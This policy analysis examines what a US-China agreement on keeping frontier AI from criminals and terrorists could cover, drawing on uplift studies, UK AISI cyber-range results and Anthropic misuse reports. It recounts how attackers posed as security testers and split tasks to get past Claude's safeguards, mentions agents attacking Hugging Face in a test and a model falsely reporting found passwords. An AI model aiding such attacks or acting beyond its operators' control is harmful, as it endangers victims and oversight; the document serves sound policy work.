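# Keeping Frontier AI Capabilities from Non-State Actors: What an Agreement Between Two Governments Could and Could Not Cover

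## What the United States and China have said about AI and non-state actors

On 14 May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices for artificial intelligence (AI). He said its purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A non-state actor is a person or group that acts without a state's lawful authority, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone attacker. Bessent was referring to the newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American companies he had just named.

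Since then, the two governments have held talks on AI, agreed to open a line for AI incidents, and spoken of "guardrails". As of 21 November 2026, neither had published any text on AI and non-state actors. Bessent's remarks are still almost the only source for the idea of a protocol.

### Models, weights and who can reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, so this year's frontier model may be ordinary next year. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers spend heavily on the training that produces the weights, but anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

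With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Every customer request passes through the company's machines, so its staff can check who a customer is, filter dangerous requests, keep logs and close accounts. A criminal who wants to use the model must either get an account, perhaps with a false name or a stolen password, and word his requests to get past the filters, or break in and steal the weights. The company can also keep the model from the public altogether. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and its aim was to stop hackers from exploiting the model, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

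With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A criminal can run the model on his own or rented machines, where nobody sees his requests and there is no account to close. He can also train it further so that it refuses less, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The model's capabilities, the cost of hardware and his own knowledge still limit him.

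A promise to keep powerful models from criminals therefore requires different measures for hosted and open-weight models. Hosted models need customer checks, monitoring and protection against theft, while for open-weight models the most important step is what the developer decides before publication. This difference matters a good deal for the United States and China because the models Bessent named are hosted, while Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

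### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Each side published its own account, and Geopolitechs found no joint statement, common project or rules in either. The Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions on its AI sector, especially export controls on chips. The Americans raised the "misuse" of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs took as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

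The word "misuse" appears again in the 2026 record. In Geneva, the misuse that the Americans complained about was at least partly by the Chinese state, so a later promise to prevent "misuse" is not necessarily a promise about criminals or terrorists.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House announced afterwards that the two sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had set a limit on AI in a formal political statement. The statement covers the two states' own arsenals and does not address what a private group might do with a model, but it showed that the two rivals could agree on a limit on AI if it was narrow enough.

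The official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, written from Tsinghua University in early September, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without another round.

### The protocol remark and Beijing's reply, May 2026

Bessent gave his CNBC interview during President Trump's visit to Beijing, amid concern about Mythos. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported that the model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software and that banks were rushing to repair their networks. Government officials feared that criminal or terrorist organisations would use the model to disrupt markets and the financial system. Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest US banks on the repairs, which may explain why a finance minister was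 the first official to speak of a protocol with China.

He did not say which models the protocol would cover, what the best practices were or when the two sides would write them down. He said that everything the American companies had done so far was voluntary. He also doubted, in Lawder's account, that there would be any discussions if China were ahead, and he spoke of putting US best practices and US values into the models and then rolling those out to the world. On that description, the protocol looks more like an American standard that China would be invited to adopt than a bargain between equals.

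Trump was vaguer when Fox News asked him about guardrails. He said that he and Xi had talked about them, that it was hard to agree on any while the two countries were competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails".

The Chinese government responded on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two heads of state had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The official report, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The Straits Times presented Guo's statement as confirmation of Bessent's remarks, but the statement confirmed only the dialogue.

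Soon after, in early June, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily quoted an expert named Teng, who listed AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors among the risks on which the two countries could cooperate. Teng was not speaking for the government, so his remark commits nobody, but it is evidence that Beijing permits discussion of the topic.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

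In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, in what would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. They met alongside that month's trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, the usual terms in such communiqués. At the earlier talks in Geneva, foreign ministry officials had led for China, and staff of the National Security Council and the State Department for the United States. In 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng handled AI along with trade.

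Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This is the closest a Chinese leader has come to Bessent's subject in published remarks, but Geneva is a reason not to read too much into it.

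Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night Washington time, the US government issued a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese side followed on 26 September with a list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). These are parallel announcements, but their passages on AI, which stand side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. Both contain two commitments:

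- a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November (in the American text) or in November (in the Chinese one);
- a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, on which one government could warn the other.

These passages are the most reliable part of the 2026 record because both governments published them. Neither mentions non-state actors, criminals, terrorists or access to models. In the item just above the AI one in the Chinese list, which covers drugs, the two governments credit their police and counter-narcotics agencies with jointly cracking several cases and arresting dozens of suspects in both countries. They were therefore willing to include joint work against private criminals in a summit document, but did not do so for AI.

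The two texts also use different names for the technology. The American text says "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text says "AI". SI is the Trump administration's official name for artificial intelligence, not for a more advanced kind of system, so an "SI incident" in a US document is an AI incident. The president adopted the term after posting that he disliked the usual one. It can confuse readers because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry was less enthusiastic. Its statement, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said that China "respects the US side's wording" but continued to use "AI".

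Around the time of the summit, Bessent said that future discussions could take up protocols for responding to critical threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is more specific than his remark in May because it names two kinds of capability. It is also weaker, since in May he said the two countries were "going to set up" a protocol, and by September he said only that they might discuss protocols.

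Chinese officials also spoke about a wider framework. Asked on 28 September whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI, Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Bessent had talked in May of extending American practice to the rest of the world. Wang and Bessent both want rules that apply beyond the two countries, but they disagree about who should write them.

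### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent described what he expected from the two presidents' next meeting, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The account of the speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention non-state actors. Testing before release could still serve the purpose he named in May, because a government or company that has not measured a model's dangerous abilities has little basis for deciding who may use it.

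Shortly before the summit, VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that other planned talks would deal with ways to manage potential misuse of the technology. Reuters cited three anonymous people who knew about the preparations. The term was again "misuse", with no indication of who might misuse the technology.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the most definite result concerns armed forces. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that SI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He then gave a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only a written text could settle which rule the leaders accepted. The Chinese version is broader and softer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans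 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. On either version, the understanding binds governments in their own use of AI, as the Lima statement did.

Trump also said at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". That statement is better attested than the phrase "minimum guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) took from a Trump interview with NBC. In the interview, he said that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The report's English reads like a translation back from another language, so the exact phrase deserves little weight. KJZZ's *Trump touts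 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's tone had changed since September, when he said he was reluctant to add any guardrails. He did not say whether the joint guardrails will have anything to do with non-state actors.

### The incident channel and the Miami meeting

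The incident channel is the only practical measure that both governments have announced. It was not yet operational when the leaders arrived in Shenzhen, according to VOA, which cited Reuters, and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting by KJZZ, The Straits Times and Rediff do not mention any announcement that it has opened. The two governments have also not published a definition of an "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A criminal group could easily carry out either of the first two, so the definition will determine whether the channel has any use against non-state actors.

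The two presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Both confirmed the meeting in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, and the Chinese list of deliverables also includes it. As of 21 November, neither government had announced an AI agenda for Miami or a draft for the leaders to consider.

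## Which actors and which capabilities to cover

Anyone who drafts a protocol for the Miami meeting, or for a later one, will have to decide which non-state actors it covers and which model capabilities to keep from them. Bessent's remarks left both questions open. The answers depend on how much AI adds to what a criminal or terrorist could already do, which researchers call uplift. AI might let a novice do something he otherwise could not, or let a skilled group do its usual work faster and against more victims. A government would cover different models depending on which of these worried it more.

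### What novices gained in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. Their five tasks together imitated reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

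The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap. They also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

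Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The researchers devised this estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one registered beforehand, but it does suggest that a tenfold gain was very unlikely for these people with these models.

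This was partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavy users of the AI were no more successful at growing cells than light users.

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no effect because the trial was too small. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. But he might now have an easier time in other ways, since the models date from mid-2025 and someone with more practice at prompting might get more out of them. The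 researchers also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the result reflects what the models could contribute without that protection.

Hong and colleagues recruited no trained biologists, and the public evidence on skilled users comes from case studies instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, includes five case studies on biology. The people involved were all working scientists, not terrorists or lone attackers, and several worked on state-backed research. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but the company's filters confined him to two of its weakest models, and the help he got was mostly clerical. Another used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses,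 the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic also writes that it can no longer give the assurance it gave about its 2025 models, which it had judged well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how many groups try, how often they succeed and how bad a success is. They judge that AI help with planning probably raises the first two, but they are less sure about severity because the physical work remains hard. They don't estimate how large these effects are, and their judgements hold only if such groups get access to capable AI. The trial's results fit these judgements reasonably well, since more people started the tasks and got further but hardly anyone finished.

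### Cyber attacks on test networks and on real ones

A cyber attack involves no lab work that a novice could get wrong, so the evidence of uplift is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built imitation company networks, called ranges, on which a model tries to carry out an entire attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second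 range, which the earlier version could not, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were small and nobody was defending them. The model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim to know how the models would fare against well-defended systems. Epoch AI reports a further objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no cyber catastrophe followed its release. That is a fair answer to the most alarming predictions, but a weaker one to the claim that ordinary crime has become easier, because more extortion and theft would not look like a catastrophe.

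Documented cases support the more modest claim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware that AI had written for him. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This is the clearest published example of AI helping a novice. The report also covers a gang that used an AI coding agent to extort money over stolen data.

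The cases from 2026 are larger. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to search for passwords, break into systems and sort what they took. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords that developers had left inside. Another breached a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one intrusion, the attackers used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. People like these could already break into companies, and AI mostly helped them do it faster and against more targets.

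A French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone in the spring of 2026 is harder to classify. He targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. He used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and he built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic argues that AI now turns minor hacktivists into something close to state-grade attackers. It may be right, but it had no comparison group, and nobody knows what he could have done without AI. Anthropic also chose these cases as its most notable, so they show what is possible but not how common it is.

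A protocol limited to the newest systems, which were Bessent's concern in May, would miss the models that criminals used in the cases Anthropic describes in the same report. Those cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the company sells widely. The only one that involved its Fable or Mythos classes was a case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another's outputs. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

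### Who counts as a non-state actor

The two governments can use the existing definition of a non-state actor in Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. China and the United States both voted for the resolution. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", in activities that it covers. This definition depends on authority rather than motive, so it covers both thieves and terrorists.

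The lone attacker is the easiest case. The hacktivist was an individual acting without any state's authorisation, so the definition covers him. A protocol that covered only designated organisations would have missed him because he belonged to none of them.

The definition also covers a gang that a state tolerates, because police who ignore a gang's crimes have not authorised them. But the government best placed to arrest the gang is the one that tolerates it, so the agreement must also require each party to act against any non-state actor on its own territory, whoever the victims are.

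The two governments may sometimes disagree about which authority in a country is lawful. Anthropic banned a cell in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including one with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. The Houthi movement controls much of that region, but most governments do not recognise it as Yemen's government. If the cell worked for the Houthis, most foreign ministries would consider it a non-state actor, while the cell would consider itself part of a government. The drafters could avoid this dispute by writing "a state that both parties recognise".

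Work done for an intelligence service is much harder to deal with, as the campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 shows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as searching networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

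Anthropic attributes the campaign to a "Chinese state-sponsored group" and does not call the operators contractors. "Sponsored" could describe a ministry's own officers, a private firm under contract, or freelancers who sell the state what they have stolen. Officers act on state authority, so a protocol on non-state actors would leave them out. A firm carrying out a government contract probably acts on state authority too, though American prosecutors would dispute that the authority was lawful. Freelancers who find a buyer afterwards had no authority when they broke in, so the definition covers them. An outside investigator can rarely tell which of the three was involved, and the sponsoring government, which could, has strong reasons not to say.

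The line between state and non-state actors is just as blurred in other cases. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for work on offensive hacking. They scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, yet the intrusions they carried out by hand were all against victims inside China. Beijing would have its own reasons to stop people like that, whoever they hoped to work for. A group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

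A presumption would handle these cases better than a finer definition. The protocol could treat every attacker as a non-state actor unless a government accepts responsibility for the attack. A government that denied any link to a hacking group would then owe the other side an investigation of the group, which it could avoid only by accepting responsibility. Governments could still investigate and find nothing, and neither side is likely to give up its own espionage. But denial would at least carry an obligation to investigate, and nobody would have to prove who was behind the attack before that obligation began.

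Private AI companies raise the opposite problem, because a careless definition includes them. OpenAI, Anthropic and private Chinese developers are not state organs, so a promise to keep frontier models from non-state actors would, if read literally, keep the models from the firms that make them. An exception for lawful development and supply solves this, provided that it covers the activity and not the company, so that it does not protect an employee who sells stolen weights. The exception also has to settle how the protocol treats distillation, which Anthropic lists as one of seven kinds of misuse, along with fraud and biological work. If the protocol's definition of "misuse" included distillation, American negotiators could use the text against Chinese competitors, which would turn a safety agreement into a trade dispute.

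The remaining case is an AI agent that acts on no one's orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. An agent is not a person or a group, and police cannot arrest it. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has suggested organising the US-China dialogue around categories from the International AI Safety Report, which separate misuse by non-state actors from malfunctions of advanced systems. An agent that escapes its operator belongs with the malfunctions, and duties should fall on the operator. If someone releases an agent on purpose, that person is the actor and the agent is a tool. In the first hours, victims will often be unable to tell whether an agent escaped or was released, so each government should warn the other without waiting to find out.

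A definition that copes with all of these could read:

> A non-state actor is any person or group acting without the lawful authority of a state that both parties recognise. The parties treat an attacker as a non-state actor unless a government accepts responsibility for the attack. The term excludes companies and researchers when they develop, supply or study AI models in compliance with the law of the party where they work. The operator of an AI agent is responsible for the agent's actions.

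### Why "terrorist" and "extremist" are poor words for the clause

US and Chinese law define terrorism differently. Negotiators will still be tempted to put the word "terrorists" in the agreement, because officials on both sides use it. The US criminal code defines terrorism as violent acts, or acts dangerous to human life, that break the criminal law and appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. China's 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law covers "propositions" as well as actions, so a person can fall under its definition for what he advocates. Its list of aims is also open-ended, finishing with "or other objectives".

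The gap is wider for extremism. American law has no general crime of that name, and the Constitution protects most extreme speech. Chinese law calls for the state to suppress extremism, and regulations issued for Xinjiang in 2017 list an "abnormal" beard and a refusal to watch state television as signs of it. Beijing also groups terrorism and extremism with separatism, which can include peaceful campaigning for Tibetan or Uyghur independence.

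The United States also interprets terrorism broadly. In 2025 the Trump administration designated several Latin American drug cartels as terrorist organisations, though most countries would call them organised crime. A presidential memorandum of September 2025 on domestic political violence listed anti-capitalism and hostility to traditional views on family and religion among the common threads in that violence.

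The two governments have also disagreed about which groups and people to list as terrorists. The United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, off one of its terrorism lists in 2020, and China protested. China put Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, on a terrorist list in 2003 and had an Interpol notice out against him until Interpol cancelled it in 2018.

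An AI protocol would increase the potential harm, because companies that host models keep records of their use. If the text obliged each side to help the other against "extremist misuse", Chinese police could ask an American company who was behind an account that had used a chatbot to translate leaflets about Xinjiang. The answer might include a name, a payment card, a rough location and months of private conversations. The company might refuse, but the police could cite a treaty obligation. An American administration could make similar requests about its own opponents abroad.

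Even a clause that did not mention extremism could cause problems if it covered "misuse" in general. Anthropic counts covert influence campaigns as misuse. Most of the nine it describes served governments, state media or paying clients, but one operator was an opposition movement in exile. A company may reasonably ban such a group for running fake accounts, but that would not justify giving the group's files to the government it opposes under an agreement on AI safety.

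The remedy is for the protocol to name acts, not beliefs. It could cover breaking into computer systems to steal, extort or disrupt, and making or trying to make biological or chemical weapons. Both states already punish these acts, whatever the culprit's politics. A clause could also bar either side from using the protocol to ask for information about speech, religion or political activity. Beijing might object that this shields separatists, but there is a useful precedent in the joint police work that Beijing credited in its own summit list. That work concerned drugs, a crime both sides define by conduct.

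### Where to set the capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra precautions are required. The quickest option would be to adopt the thresholds that American developers already use.

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one or could do the whole job without people. In cybersecurity, High covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Anthropic similarly has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic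 technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons whose harm could go far beyond past catastrophes.

These levels are useful because they already exist and distinguish help to novices from help to experts. But each company decides whether its model has reached a level, and it can change the definitions. Vague words such as "meaningful" also give a company room to decide that a model it wants to launch falls below the threshold. Chinese negotiators would have to accept definitions written by two American firms, which is close to Bessent's idea of rolling out American standards, and Beijing would dislike it about as much.

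The evidence on uplift also shows that a threshold is only as good as the test behind it. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models beat experts on written biology tests, yet the novices in their trial gained little in laboratory work. A threshold based on written tests alone would have put those models in a higher class than their practical effect justified. Cyber tests can mislead in the other direction. AISI caps the computing effort in one set of tests so that it can compare models over time, and warns that the capped results understate what the models can do. If a threshold did not specify the computing effort, a developer could stay below the threshold by using very little in the test.

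Governments could write their own test and keep it classified. Developers could not train their models on the questions, and the test could draw on secret knowledge of real pathogens and real weaknesses in power grids or banks without giving attackers a guide. This makes a classified test attractive for a purely national rule, but rival governments could not show each other their tests without revealing what they know about weapons and about their own defences. Each would have to take the other's word that a model had passed. A classified test is therefore much better suited to parallel commitments, which each side makes for its own reasons and the two announce together, than to a shared threshold. The two sides could still exchange a few unclassified tests to check whether they grade models in roughly the same way.

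Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, proposes that instead of setting fixed red lines, the two countries track changes in risk and tie them to levels of response. This is appealing because capabilities change quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. A fixed limit negotiated in May could be out of date before the leaders signed it. Graded responses also suit uncertain evidence like the biology trial's, which would justify closer monitoring but hardly a ban.

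The idea's weakness is that a "change in risk" is easier to dispute than a test score. Without an agreed measure, each government could find that its own companies' models had changed the risk very little. The agreement therefore needs some fixed points, and the two approaches work well enough together if tests define the steps and the response grows with each step. The table shows how that might look.

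| Step | Cyber attacks | Biology | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The model completes attacks on small, undefended test networks, as Mythos Preview did for AISI | Novices with AI get further in laboratory work but finish no more often, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Test more often and tell the other government |
| Restrict | The model completes attacks on networks with active defenders | Novices with AI finish clearly more often, or experts save months of work on a dangerous agent | Limit access to customers whose identity the company has checked |
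| Withhold | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems without human help | The model helps experts to create a new agent with pandemic potential | Keep the model from general release |

The steps describe what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. If the protocol covered only frontier models, it would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as newer ones appeared, even though criminals were still using the older model. The tests should use a stated amount of computation and run with the safety filters off, because a thief or a clever user may get round the filters. Each significant version of a model should also be tested. Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones between two AISI reports a month apart, with no change of name.

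## How a capability reaches a non-state actor, and how long a restriction delays it

Once a model crosses a threshold, the two governments have to keep its capabilities from criminals and terrorists, who could get them by at least six routes. A government can close a route only if it has authority over whoever controls it. The table lists who controls each route and gives times measured from the day the capability first appears in any model.

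| Route | Who could close it | Whom they answer to | When it could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account on a hosted model, under a false name or through a reseller | The developer, the cloud host and the reseller | Washington for American models, Beijing for Chinese ones; a foreign reseller may answer to neither | The day the model goes on general sale |
| Stolen weights, or an insider | The developer, with help from its government's security services | Washington or Beijing | Any time after training |
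| A published open-weight model | The developer, but only before publication | Beijing for the leading models in recent cyber tests; Washington for American ones; neither for the rest | About 4 to 7 months later, for cyber skills |
| Distillation | The company whose model is being copied, or the copier's government | Washington for the American companies, Beijing for the Chinese ones | When the copier publishes or sells the new model |
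| Training or adapting a model on rented computers | Cloud companies | Washington, Beijing or neither | For adapting, once someone publishes suitable weights; for training, when the cost has fallen far enough |
| A gift from a state | That state | Itself | Any time after the state gets the model |

### Accounts, thefts, rentals and gifts

The cheapest way for a non-state actor to get a capability is through an account with a developer. Developers check their customers, but determined ones get through. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Lawfare reported. Such operations can also involve stolen payment cards and API keys (the codes that let a program use a model), according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Copying a model this way takes a huge number of answers, which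 makes the copier conspicuous, but a criminal may need only one account and so may be harder to notice.

A non-state actor who can use a model still has to get past its safeguards, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that users can circumvent many of them. Not releasing the model seems to work better. In one case, a Russian-speaking criminal tried to gain access to an unreleased Claude model and failed.

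Theft can happen before a model is on sale. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The alleged recipients were businesses, but an insider could also sell to a gang. Weights can also leak without a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues mention Llama, which Meta gave to researchers on request and which appeared online a week later.

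*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a state needs only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most companies' AI projects. Reading a company's messages is easier than stealing its model weights, but it is a useful first step toward stealing them.

A non-state actor could rent computers either to train a frontier model from scratch or to adapt a published one. Training from scratch takes a very large cluster of chips, which a cloud company would notice and a gang could hardly afford. Adapting a published model takes much less computing power, and Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team with access to the weights can cheaply remove some safeguards. A rule requiring cloud companies to check anyone who rents a large cluster would therefore catch people trying to train a model but miss most people adapting one.

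A state could also give a model to a militia or hacking group that it supports. The two governments could each promise not to do this and would give up little by promising, though neither could easily check that the other had complied. Their promises would not bind a third state. Any state has a reason to hesitate before giving away a model's weights, because it could never take them back, whereas it could later close an account. Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states among the "rogue actors" they want to keep from powerful AI, so their policy covers such a state as well as the group it might supply. A protocol about non-state actors would have to ban such gifts explicitly.

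### Distillation and the US accusation of September 2026

A capability copied by distillation usually reaches a criminal through an open-weight model. One company trains a model on the answers of another company's model and publishes the weights, which the criminal then downloads. The main effect of distillation is therefore that open-weight models catch up sooner.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). The agencies alleged that the firms had used millions of requests since at least late 2024 to copy models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google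 and xAI, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and platforms. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the agencies also considered the copying a military danger because it improved China's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

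The Chinese government rejected the allegations. A foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had itself accused American companies of training on Chinese material.

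The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the more specific charge of unauthorised access. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts is some evidence for that charge, though Anthropic is an interested party. Neither side has published a measurement of how much sooner the Chinese models arrived because of the copying. The agencies say that copying makes development "significantly" shorter, which is plausible, but a drafter could not turn that into a number of months. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that models built this way may not keep up once American companies get better at detecting the copying.

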